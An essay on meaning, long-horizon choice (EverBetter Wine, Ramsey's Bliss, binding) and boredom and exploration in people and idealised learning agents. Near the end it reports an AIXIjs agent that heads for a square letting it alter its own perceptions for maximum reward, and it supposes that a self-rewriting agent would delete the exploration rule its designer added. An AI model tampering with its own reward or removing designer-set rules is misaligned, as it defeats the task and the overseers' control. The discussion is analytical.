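In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways technology could make human effort redundant. The first is that machines might take over all paid work. He considers this a fairly superficial problem because people could learn to live well through hobbies, art, sport, conversation and spirituality. The second is "deep redundancy", in which machines also make much of people's effort outside work pointless. For example, tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she slept, and direct editing of her brain could teach her a language without study.

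Bostrom asks what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it ever caught it. In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, he compares deep utopia to a particle accelerator, because its extreme conditions let us study the basic elements of our values. The Independent reports that he proposes five "rings of defence" to protect human life against emptiness.

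Goods that never depended on being useful survive most easily. Besides pleasure, Astral Codex Ten lists the appreciation of art and of scientific truths that people no longer need to discover. Machines could supply more art and increase people's capacity to appreciate both art and scientific truths. Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of interesting art, but suggests that she could adjust her sense of what is interesting to notice finer differences.

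He is more confident that she would keep enjoying tea. She might find nothing new in Shakespeare after a few decades, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. At just over two cups a day, satiation should have enough time to wear off between cups. But she would have hardly anything to strive for in drinking tea, even if she enjoyed it for ever.

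For people who want to strive, Bostrom proposes "artificial purpose", in which machines design challenges suited to people's enhanced abilities. This is close to Suits's answer. People can already reach summits by helicopter, but climbers don't think this makes climbing pointless.

According to Astral Codex Ten, sport might not survive a complete understanding of the human body. Suppose a computer could use a weightlifter's genes and training to predict exactly how much she could lift in two years. Competitions would then mostly show who had missed the fewest training sessions. This is Yorke's problem about knowing the result, and very good biology would be enough to cause it, even without omniscience.

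Some people will also want to make a real difference to someone else. Bostrom suggests that one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to help. If the sadness would reduce well-being by 10 units and the climber has an 80 per cent chance of success, the promise carries an expected loss of 2 units. It is worthwhile only if the purpose it gives them both is worth more than that. The promise also resembles fostering suffering to create a need for reform, which Setiya calls insane.

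Bostrom's most promising examples are wishes that only a particular person can fulfil. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine can't remember her for them. Religious rituals are similar, since a robot can't fast on a believer's behalf. Much simpler goals can also be like this. A machine can put a pizza on the table, but if a woman wants her daughter to have a pizza made by her mother, the woman has to make it herself.

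Technology can't take these goals away, but people may come to doubt them. The daughter, for example, may not care who made the pizza. Astral Codex Ten points out that people with enormous intelligence might work out which religion, if any, was true. If none was, the rituals would lose their point, and if one was, going to church might feel like paying taxes. The review prefers another of Bostrom's suggestions, which is to have zones where the machines don't operate, so that a climber who falls dies. The danger there would be real, though people would have chosen to create it.

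Bostrom also asks whether a meaningful life has to be useful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which would be impossible if machines did everything better. Bostrom thinks it may be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and that Utopians would have more opportunity to do so than we have. Like Mill, he would have people turn to contemplation when the work of improvement is finished.

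In a 2024 review, Matthew Hammerton observes that Bostrom offers this as one plausible theory of meaning but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that rich experiences could make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton objects that he doesn't explain how to weigh the two. A critic quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom surveys every possible answer and avoids the harder job of making specific predictions. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* objects that Bostrom considers only what would give humans purpose.

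The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) questions whether the need for purpose is permanent. People may value being useful because their culture taught them to, and over a very long life they might stop. Utopians who had changed this way wouldn't need games or promises to give them a purpose. But someone who values being useful today might regard the change as a loss, even if she expected to be content afterwards.

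## Goals with no highest point, and the danger of waiting for ever

An agent that can finish its goal may have nothing left to do afterwards, but one that could always serve its goal better by waiting may never act. The owner of a bottle of John Pollock's EverBetter Wine, which never stops improving, faces the second problem. In *Holistic Rationality* (2006), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera about rational choice over time, the owner is immortal, and never drinking the wine is the worst possible result for her.

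Other goals could work the same way. An immortal might want the most intense pleasure she can have, and find that each year of preparation would make it more intense. A historian might want to publish the most complete history of Rome possible, and find that each year in the archives would improve it.

### Why the owner never drinks

Five assumptions together produce the problem:

1. The wine is better each day than it was the day before.
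2. The owner can drink it only once.
3. Waiting costs her nothing. She doesn't discount the future, and neither she nor the bottle will ever come to harm.
4. Never drinking the wine is worse than drinking it on any day.
5. She decides afresh every day, by comparing drinking today with drinking tomorrow.

If she had an endless supply of the wine, she could drink a glass every evening and still have better ones to come. If she were a collector who preferred owning the wine to drinking it, never opening the bottle would suit her. The wine can improve every year without ever becoming infinitely good. For example, if its quality after n years is 1 − 1/n, it reaches 0.9 after ten years and 0.99 after a hundred, but never 1.

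The first four assumptions mean that there is no best day to drink, but she could still choose a good one. She waits for ever because of how she decides. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a paper on such decisions, describes the general pattern, in which each choice in an endless series seems reasonable but the series leads to a "limit choice" much worse than the earlier choices would suggest. In the last example, the value of the wine approaches 1, while the value of never drinking it is 0.

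*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) identifies a mistake in this kind of reasoning. In one of its stories, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, and each evening God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The owner of the wine makes the same mistake when she compares drinking it today with drinking it tomorrow, because she isn't going to drink it tomorrow.

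Even after correcting this mistake, she doesn't know when to drink. If she expects to wait for ever, she should drink today, but if she expects to drink tomorrow, she should wait. Suppose she thinks day 50 is the last day she would be willing to drink. If the bottle were still full on day 51, she would face an eternity without the wine, so she would drink it then. Knowing this, she should wait on day 50. An owner who predicts her own behaviour perfectly and always chooses what is best from that day on therefore can't have any consistent plan.

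### A best year to drink

Discounting can give her a best time to drink. Suppose the wine's quality equals its age in years and her discount factor is 0.95 per year. A bottle that she drinks after n years is then worth n × 0.95ⁿ to her today. This is 5.99 after ten years, 6.44 after 30 and only 0.59 after a hundred. The highest value is about 7.2, and years 19 and 20 tie for it:

19 × 0.95¹⁹ = 20 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 7.17.

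Years 19 and 20 tie because waiting the extra year raises the quality from 19 to 20, and 0.95 × 20 is 19. Before year 19, the improvement from another year more than makes up for the delay, but from year 20 on it doesn't. A more patient owner, with a discount factor of 0.99, would be indifferent between years 99 and 100, and the wine would be worth about 36.6 to her today.

The discount could reflect risk rather than impatience. If the bottle had a 5 per cent chance of breaking each year, an immortal owner who cared equally about every year of her life would calculate the same expected values.

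Discounting gives her a reason to stop waiting only because the wine's improvement slows in percentage terms. If its quality rose by 6 per cent every year, each year of waiting would multiply its discounted value by 1.06 × 0.95, or 1.007, so she would again always do better to wait.

In such a case, no optimal policy exists. A policy is a rule for what an agent will do in every situation, and it is optimal if no other policy beats it. Aslanides and colleagues use only discount weights with a finite sum, but still note that an optimal policy may not exist if the agent's utility has no upper limit. A more intelligent agent would have the same problem, because there is no best policy to find.

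### Ramsey's Bliss

The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey studied a similar problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He asked how much of its income a nation should save if it lasted for ever. A nation that saves more now can consume more later, so it might seem that it should always put off enjoying its wealth. Ramsey refused to discount later enjoyment, calling discounting "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination.

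Without discounting, adding up enjoyment doesn't show which plan is better. A nation that enjoys 7 units every year for ever has an infinite total, and so does one that enjoys 8. Ramsey instead assumed that there is a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. If Bliss is 8 units a year, a nation that stays at 7 has an infinite shortfall, while one that averages 5 for twenty years and then reaches Bliss has a total shortfall of 60.

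This leads to a simple rule. The amount the nation saves each year, multiplied by the enjoyment that spending one more pound would bring, should equal the gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment. In symbols,

s × u(x) = B − (U(x) − V(a)).

Here s is the amount saved per year and x is the amount spent. U(x) is the enjoyment from that spending, and u(x) is the extra enjoyment from one more pound. V(a) is the burden of an amount of work a, and B is Bliss.

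Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that earns £500 a year. He assumed that spending £200 a year gives a utility of 3, that Bliss is 8 and requires £5,000 a year, and that the amount the family works doesn't change. If it spends £200 and saves £300, it is 5 units short of Bliss. At that level of spending, another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 × 1/60 is 5, so the rule holds. The family should therefore save three-fifths of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

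The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to derive the rule. Suppose the family spends one more pound this year and so saves £299 instead of £300. It gains 1/60 of a unit of enjoyment, but it reaches every later stage on the way to Bliss about 1/300 of a year late. It stays at its present level for an extra 1/300 of a year instead of being at Bliss, so it loses 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. The gain equals the loss, so the family can't do better by saving a little more or a little less.

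Ramsey's nation doesn't postpone all its enjoyment, because every year below Bliss adds to the total shortfall it wants to keep small. The owner of EverBetter Wine can't calculate a shortfall if the wine has no maximum quality. Ramsey considered whether enjoyment might increase without limit as a nation got richer, but he dismissed the idea because he thought economic causes alone could produce only a finite rate of enjoyment.

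If he was wrong, a nation could behave like the wine's owner. Suppose every pound it spends brings the same enjoyment however rich it is, and savings earn 5 per cent a year. A pound spent today would bring 1 unit of enjoyment, but if saved it would bring 1.05 units next year or 1.1025 the year after. Because waiting another year would always bring more enjoyment, the nation would save everything and never spend it.

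Ramsey also assumed that people's capacity for enjoyment stays the same. If they habituate, and need ever more consumption to get the same enjoyment, no fixed income will keep them at Bliss. He thought the most serious omission from his theory was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved. That risk is a reason to enjoy some of it sooner.

Later economists found cases in which a nation has no best plan. In a simple model of production, Koopmans found that an optimal path exists with a discount rate of zero, as Ramsey wanted, but not with a negative one. A negative rate would give later enjoyment more weight than earlier enjoyment. *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (Fabbri, Faggian and Freni, 2016) describes an economy with no discounting that has a single best steady state but no optimal plan. So a nation can have a clear long-run target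 and still have no best way to pursue it.

### The costs of discounting and of a limit on utility

The main drawback of discounting is that most of an endless life hardly counts, as in the choice between Haydn and the oyster. An immortal who adopted a discount factor of 0.95 just to make herself drink the wine would also have to apply it to her health and her friendships.

Discounting can also make an agent consume too much too soon. Ramsey showed that if a community discounts enjoyment at a higher rate than its savings earn, it will use up its capital and go into debt until it has barely enough to live on. If different families discount at different rates, the patient ones eventually reach Bliss and the others end up at subsistence.

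Ramsey's moral objection may not apply to someone deciding when to drink her own wine. In an earlier talk to a Cambridge society, he expressed a different attitude to the future. In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) accepts the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. A person might reasonably care less about her own distant pleasures but still think a government shouldn't neglect people not yet born.

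Another way out is to cap the agent's utility, as Ramsey's Bliss does. The choice of when to drink then matters less, although there is still no best time, because wine with a quality of 1 − 1/n improves every year. Arntzenius and colleagues' advice is to "pick a large number". If she drinks after 1,000 years, she gets 0.999, and waiting longer could add no more than 0.001. But the cap doesn't make her follow this advice. Lattimore and Hutter's short-sighted agent never took its reward, even though the reward could never exceed 1.

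If she also discounts the future, there is a best year to drink the wine. With a discount factor of 0.95, a wine whose quality in year n is 1 − 1/n is worth most in year 5, at about 0.62. Drinking it very late is then hardly better than never drinking it, because both are worth almost nothing today.

A limit on utility makes the agent almost indifferent to differences that may matter a great deal. Suppose that living for n years has a utility of 1 − 1/n, and that dying now has a utility of 0. Living for 1,000 years is then worth 0.999. A 999 in 1,000 chance of living for a million years, with immediate death otherwise, is worth slightly less, so the agent would turn down the gamble, though many people might take it.

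Arntzenius and colleagues object to requiring every rational agent to have such a limit. They imagine that Methuselah prefers any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, as long as the extra life would be long enough. For a one-in-a-million chance, he might want ten million years, and for a smaller chance he would want more. His preferences seem coherent, but no utility function with an upper limit can represent them. They accept that a particular person's utility may have a limit, but argue that decision theorists shouldn't impose one just to avoid puzzles.

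### Settling for good enough

The owner could also decide that a certain quality is good enough and drink the wine when it reaches that level. This is called satisficing. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that a rational person may satisfice even when she knows that a better option is available.

The usual case for satisficing is that looking for the best option takes time and effort. Someone buying a house may sensibly accept a good one instead of viewing every house in the country. But the owner of the wine doesn't need to search, and she loses nothing by waiting. She needs Slote's stronger claim that she may knowingly choose the worse of two options because it is good enough.

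Suppose she sets her standard at a quality of 50. In year 50 she drinks the wine, although it would have been better in year 51 and she would have lost nothing by waiting. She can't explain why her standard should be 50 instead of 51. If she had set it at 1, she would have drunk the wine after a year and missed nearly everything that made it special. She must therefore choose a standard that is high enough, which is almost the same problem as choosing a year.

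Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a case in which God lets a person choose any finite length of life. If each extra year is worth as much as the one before, they think there is no answer to how many years she should ask for, except relative to an arbitrary threshold. We can say only that asking for more years is always better than asking for fewer. They think she can still simply name a number, just as a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay will go to one of them rather than starve.

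A satisficer also has to decide what to do after reaching her standard. If she wanted only enough knowledge, she would have no reason to keep learning once she had it, so setting a standard can turn an endless goal into one she can complete.

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock later argued that real agents face a version of this problem all the time, even without magical wine. For example, an office robot might be able to deliver a document to either of two offices, the first of which is slightly closer. Delivering it to the first office is better than delivering it to the second, but delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering it to the first. Delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still, and the robot can keep adding useful steps to either plan.

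Pollock concludes that an agent should combine the plans it has adopted into a "master plan" and judge a new plan by whether adding it makes the master plan better. It shouldn't look for an optimal plan, since it can almost always extend a plan into a better one. It can't avoid this problem by planning its whole future at once, because there are far too many possible situations. An agent that distinguished just 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for about 10⁹⁰ of them.

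Pollock holds that an agent choosing between two master plans should prefer the one with the higher expected value. This is sensible advice for a robot with documents to deliver, but a wine owner who follows it will never drink the wine. If she plans to drink it in year 50 and then thinks of waiting until year 51, the new plan is better, so she should adopt it. She can keep improving her plan this way for ever.

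### Binding oneself to a plan

The owner could instead make her decision irreversible. She might put the wine in a safe that opens after 50 years and pours it straight into her glass. She would then drink a very good wine, even if she would have preferred on the day to wait longer.

Arntzenius and colleagues use a story about Eve to show how valuable it can be to bind yourself to a plan. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that she makes every decision within an hour. She wants to eat as much as she can, but she cares more about staying in the Garden of Eden, and she will be expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she always seems to do better by taking the next one. If she can bind herself at the start to taking only the first million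 pieces, she can eat well and stay. If she can't, and is sure that taking one piece won't influence her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues think she is rationally required to take every piece, so she is expelled because she can't bind herself and not because she is irrational.

Philosophy, et cetera rejects this view of rationality. It argues that a person should identify with her whole life rather than the present moment, and treat a resolution made from this wider perspective as having authority over her later choices. The post compares this to a social contract, in which each momentary self gives up some freedom for the good of the whole person. An owner who has resolved to drink in year 50 should therefore drink then, even though year 51 would be better.

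Arntzenius and colleagues reply that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences of choices couldn't motivate anyone. When Eve has taken a million pieces, her plan gives her no reason to refuse the next one, which she still wants. The disagreement is about whether having made a resolution is a reason to keep it. If the owner keeps her resolutions, she can already bind herself and doesn't need the safe. If she doesn't, telling her in year 50 that she has a reason to keep her resolution may not make her open the bottle.

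How firmly an agent must bind itself depends on the case. If Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of weakening each time, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many pieces and lose her place in the Garden. The owner of the wine needs much less resolve, because she has to succeed only once. If from year 50 onwards she has only a one-in-ten chance each evening of keeping her resolution to drink the wine, she will still drink it with probability 1, after ten evenings on average.

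Binding also has drawbacks. The owner must still pick an arbitrary year, since a later one would always have been better. She also can't respond to new information. If she learned in year 49 that the wine would double in quality the following year and then improve only slightly, she would want to wait until year 51, but the safe would open anyway. She could design a safe that allowed for such news only if she thought of it in advance.

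Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, criticises how Arntzenius and colleagues use binding to defend standard decision theory. They hold that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. If he is right, we have some reason to doubt standard decision theory when an owner who follows it never drinks. But even a better theory couldn't identify the best day to drink, because there isn't one.

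Plans can also help with goals that an agent has to pursue for ever. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say either "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time. He always says "0" and loses. They think he was irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to keep saying "1". An immortal who wanted never to stop learning would be in a similar position, because skipping any one lesson would not defeat her goal. She could therefore skip every lesson, unless she had made learning a habit or enjoyed the lessons for their own sake.

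## Whether boredom is a tool or a value in itself

An immortal who skips every lesson may eventually get bored with whatever she does instead, and might then go back to class. Many psychologists think the purpose of boredom is to move people on from options they have used up. On this view boredom is a tool, and an agent with a better way of deciding when to move on wouldn't need it. Yudkowsky thinks people have also come to want novelty for its own sake. If he is right, an agent without this taste might serve its own goals perfectly and still live in a way we would think worthless.

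### Boredom as a signal to move on

One group of theories connects boredom with opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a person gives up. The blog post *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue* summarises one such theory, proposed by Robert Kurzban and his colleagues. A task feels more boring when it uses attention that a person could give to something more rewarding. Suppose a woman is filing papers, which she values at 5 units an hour. If her only alternative is staring at the wall, worth 2, she loses nothing by carrying on. If her friends start a card game next door that would be worth 12, she loses 7 units an hour by continuing to file and gets bored, although the filing hasn't changed. The theory also explains why people sitting near a forbidden Lego puzzle were more bored than people in an empty room.

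*The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to distinguish boredom from mental fatigue. Agrawal and colleagues think both feelings arise because a person must sometimes give up reward now to do better later. Fatigue reflects the value of pausing to process what she already knows, and boredom reflects the value of exploring for new information.

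Boredom makes people want to do something else, but not any particular thing. *Boredom and curiosity*, a 2024 review, compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular dish. This may be why bored people sometimes choose unpleasant things. In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) suggest that as any emotion fades, boredom encourages people to seek a different one, even a negative one. In an experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people who had grown bored with pleasant material tended to choose unpleasant material next, and vice versa.

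Danckert and Elpidorou think each of these theories is incomplete. If boredom were only a need for novelty, regular family meals would bore everyone and a lecture in an unknown language would bore no one. If it were only a measure of opportunity cost, it would be hard to distinguish from effort and fatigue, which also rise when better options are available. Neither theory explains why people who are frequently bored so often fail to do anything about it.

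A third theory is that poor attention causes boredom, but the direction of causation is unclear. In one study of a task that required steady concentration, people's initial boredom was unrelated to their early mistakes. Later, mistakes and boredom each predicted more of the other.

In Danckert and Elpidorou's own account, boredom signals that a person's engagement has left the range they want. This account can fit all these findings, partly because the wanted range can be almost anything. To test it, researchers would have to set people's expectations before giving them a repetitive task, as Danckert and Elpidorou propose.

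Some neuroscientists think the brain works to reduce errors in its predictions. Critics ask why people don't then sit in dark rooms, where nothing surprising happens, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker arranges to see an endless row of zeros. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that boredom depends on how fast the errors are shrinking as well as how large they are. In a dark room there are soon no errors left to reduce, and in front of a television showing random patterns the errors never shrink, so a person would get bored with both. They think a robot with a similar boredom signal would work less efficiently but learn more independently.

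### What the electric shocks show

The most famous evidence that people will go to extremes to escape boredom is an experiment that Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published in 2014. The details are less dramatic than the title of Scientific American's report on it, *Guys Prefer Electric Shocks to Boredom*.

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 55 students first felt a mild electric shock, and 76 per cent of them said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that would repeat the shock, and was told to enjoy their own thoughts. Twenty-five students pressed the button, including 71 per cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women. Most of them pressed it once or twice, but one pressed it 119 times and another 190 times.

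Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, point out that only 17 per cent took more than two shocks. Someone who takes two shocks of two seconds each is being shocked for less than half a per cent of the 15 minutes, so it is odd to say that she prefers shocks to thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy their thoughts, and had changed their minds as the data came in. The students who shocked themselves did not report more boredom than those who didn't, which counts against the idea that boredom drove them to it.

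Eder and colleagues ran four further experiments with 254 people to find out why people choose to shock themselves. In the first, participants had a choice of buttons that gave a mild, familiar, strong or random shock, and 62 of the 70 shocked themselves. Many took the strong and random shocks too, although the mild one would have been enough if they only wanted a distraction from thinking. In the third experiment, one button gave no shock, and 30 of 34 people still chose to be shocked at least once. In the fourth, giving people pleasant topics to think about made no significant difference.

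The researchers concluded that many people were simply curious about the shocks, but one piece of their evidence is weak. When participants in the second experiment could try every shock beforehand, the share who pressed fell from 62 of 70 to 47 of 59. They called this drop significant, but their test seems to have treated the first share as an exact figure instead of an estimate from 70 people. Comparing the two samples directly gives about an 8 per cent probability of a drop this large by chance.

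The timing of the presses is more persuasive. In the two experiments that recorded it, people pressed most often in the first few minutes, and in the third experiment they first pressed after only 47 seconds on average. Boredom should grow during a long wait, whereas curiosity about a button should fade after a few presses.

Boredom probably plays a part too. Danckert and Elpidorou cite studies in which researchers made some participants bored and others sad, and the bored ones shocked themselves more. These studies are better evidence than the original experiment because the researchers controlled how people felt. Whichever motive was stronger, people accepted pain for an experience that was no further use to them. An agent that explored only to improve its later results would have had no reason to press a button it had already tried.

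### Yudkowsky's case for novelty as a terminal goal

Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities that matter most to the value of the future. He thinks people shouldn't get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence, but should get bored with playing the same level of a video game forever, even if the colours change slightly each time. He concludes that we should look for novelty at a level between the basic processes that keep us going and the general abilities and values that make us who we are. Something counts as novel, roughly, if it can give us an insight we don't already have.

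Yudkowsky uses a conscious chess program to illustrate the danger of getting bored at the wrong level. Every game seems different to the program until it learns to watch its own code and sees itself running the same routine to evaluate every position. He has a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would make every problem boring in this way, though he doesn't expect it to. A mind that could edit itself might decide never to be bored by its own workings.

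His main argument is that an ideal optimiser would not share this taste for novelty. He imagines an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. At first it would spend a lot of effort looking for better methods, but as the improvements got smaller, it would spend less time searching and more time making paperclips. At every stage it would repeat the best method it had found so far, without getting bored.

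A simple calculation shows how such an agent could decide when to stop searching. Suppose its factory makes 100 paperclips a day. An untried method has a 1 per cent chance of making 150 a day and otherwise makes none, and testing it takes a day. If the agent has N days left, testing changes the expected total by

0.01 × 150 × N + 0.99 × 100 × (N − 1) − 100 × N = 0.5N − 99.

The agent should therefore test the method only if it has more than 198 days left. If it has already tried the most promising ideas, and the next one has only a 0.1 per cent chance of working, it needs more than 1,998 days. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate more repetition because they have less time left to use what they discover.

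He thinks human boredom began as a tool of this kind. Evolution favoured ancestors who explored, just as it favoured those who enjoyed sex, but people now want novelty and sex for their own sake. They try new things that will never be useful to them, and they use contraception.

Suppose an oracle truthfully told the woman who likes pizza that she would never enjoy any other dish as much and would never tire of pizza. She would stop trying new dishes if her only reason was to find a better one, but she might continue if she also valued novelty for itself. If pizza is worth 20 units to her and a typical new dish is worth 16, plus a bonus of 5 for being new, she will choose a new dish every evening until she runs out.

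A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that boredom is useful to an agent with almost any goal. An efficient search avoids looking in the same place twice, so an agent whose world is largely unexplored will behave as if it were bored. On this view, the paperclip-maker settles on one method only because its search has nothing left to find. But the agent avoids repeating failed tests while it keeps using a method that works, and the calculation shows that it may stop searching while untried methods remain. The commenter is right that the search could last a long time in a large universe, so an agent that doesn't value novelty might look curious for millions of years.

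The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the same discussion. He asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. Many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, sex and social status. When they do want a new car or a promotion, Hanson thinks they want it as a sign of status, not because they expect to learn anything.

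Other commenters replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. The same people eat different meals and watch different films. Someone who plays the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times may notice finer details each time, or enjoy her friends' company as they play. But another commenter observed that this reply can go too far, because if rewatching a film counts as novelty, the word has lost its ordinary meaning. Yudkowsky's argument requires people to want novelty at his middle level, and a new detail in a familiar film may be closer to the change of colour that he thinks shouldn't count.

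Status can't be the whole explanation, since nearly everyone in O'Brien's study of virtual tours chose a new city even though the choice could hardly have impressed anyone. But they also expected to enjoy the new city more, so they may have wanted novelty as a means to pleasure. Testing Yudkowsky's claim would require a choice between something new and something people know they will enjoy more, and few experiments offer one.

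### Reward-seekers that stop exploring too early

Even if exploration is only a tool, an agent may put it down too soon. AIXI, the idealised learner on which Ring and Orseau based their agents, always chooses what would bring the most reward on average, given the probabilities it assigns to different worlds. Aslanides and colleagues report that Orseau proved in 2010 that this agent doesn't explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. In the weak sense of the term, an agent is asymptotically optimal if

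(1/n) × [(V*₁ − V₁) + (V*₂ − V₂) + … + (V*ₙ − Vₙ)] → 0

as the number of steps n grows. Here V*ₜ is the future reward, after discounting, that the best possible policy could expect at step t, and Vₜ is what the agent's own policy can expect. In other words, the agent's average shortfall must eventually disappear.

The paperclip factory illustrates how an agent can fail this test without making a mistake by its own standards. Suppose that the factory will run for ever and the agent discounts production by a factor of 0.99 a day. Making 100 paperclips a day is then worth 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000. Testing the new method is worth

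0.01 × 15,000 + 0.99 × 9,900 = 9,951,

so the agent doesn't test it. Tomorrow it will have the same beliefs and make the same choice. If the new method would in fact have worked, the agent will make 100 paperclips a day for ever when it could have made 150, and its shortfall will never shrink. Orseau's theorem doesn't imply that this happens in every world, only that the agent's way of choosing can't rule it out.

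Simulated versions of AIXI also stop exploring early. In the maze where Aslanides and colleagues tested their knowledge-seekers, two reward-seekers effectively stopped at about step 150. One had the correct information that the maze contained exactly one reward machine, so it was right to stay at that machine once it found it. The other allowed for several. In a larger maze with more than one machine, an agent of this second kind stayed at a poor one and never found the best. These agents planned only a few steps ahead, so some of their short-sightedness came from the software's limits rather than the theory.

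In another experiment in *AIXIjs*, one square of the maze let a reward-seeker change its own perceptions so that it always received the maximum reward. The agent searched for the machine as usual until this square came within the six steps it could plan. It then went straight there and stopped pursuing anything else, much like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker with its box.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, is a remedy for agents that stop exploring too early. At each step, the agent estimates how much information it could gain by only exploring for a while. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it explores for one effective horizon. Otherwise it pursues reward as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates doubts that it ignored at first. Suppose the threshold at step t is 1/√t bits, and the agent estimates that it could gain 0.05 bits by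 exploring a corridor. It will ignore the corridor for the first 400 steps and then explore it.

Lattimore's rule, BayesExp, makes the agent asymptotically optimal, but unlike human boredom, it depends on how much the agent could still learn, regardless of how often the agent has repeated itself. Once nothing remains to be learned, the agent can settle into a routine, like Cohen and colleagues' inquisitive learner, whereas a person might get bored.

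The rule can also be wasteful by the agent's own estimates. The factory agent would expect to lose the equivalent of 49 paperclips by testing the new method. Its designer might accept that loss because she wants the agent to do well in whichever world it is in. But if the agent could rewrite itself and cared only about discounted paperclips, it would have a reason to delete the rule. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an optimiser would keep exploring for ever only if exploring was part of what it wanted.

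A guarantee of eventual success also doesn't make an agent explore well in the meantime. In Thompson sampling, another method with the same guarantee, the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a while as if it were true. In the maze, the agent picked a square, went there and waited for a reward that usually didn't come. In 50 runs, it never found the machine in the first 50 steps.

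### Dissatisfaction as an aid to learning

People can't calculate expected information gain over every possible world, so a cruder signal may be more useful to them than to an ideal agent. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this idea with simple agents that learn the value of each action by trial and error, without building a map of their world. They distinguish the reward that the task pays, which determines the agent's score, from the signal the agent learns from. That signal is

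w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much the agent responds to the reward itself, to whether the reward exceeds Q, and to whether it exceeds ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that led to the highest scores.

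The agents moved around a grid of 49 squares, divided by walls, with food in the corner opposite their starting point. Each step on the food square earned a reward of 1, and steps on ordinary squares earned nothing. The table shows the average total reward for the best agent of each type.

| World | Reward only | Expectations only | Aspiration only | Aspiration and expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
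| Food stays in one place (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent restarts on a random square after each meal (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

An aspiration level helps because it makes the agent dissatisfied with every square without food. If the aspiration is 0.95, an empty square gives a signal of −0.95, so the agent lowers its estimate for that square below zero. Its estimate for unvisited squares is still zero, so it prefers to go somewhere new. When it reaches the food, the signal is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is enough to make it stay. The agent that learns only from reward gets a signal of zero from every empty square and wanders among them at random.

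Dissatisfaction also helps when the food moves. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent corrects a tenth of any error at each step. An agent that has learned from reward alone values the food square at about 100. When the food disappears, each step there lowers this estimate by only 0.1 per cent, so it takes nearly 700 steps to halve. An agent with an aspiration of 0.9 values the same square at only 10. Once the food is gone, its reward falls short of the aspiration by 0.9 at every step. Its estimate falls to zero in just over 100 steps, and unexplored squares then look better.

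Adding expectations raised the score in this changing world from 2,669 to 2,846. The gain is modest compared with the variation between individual agents, whose scores had a standard deviation of more than 500.

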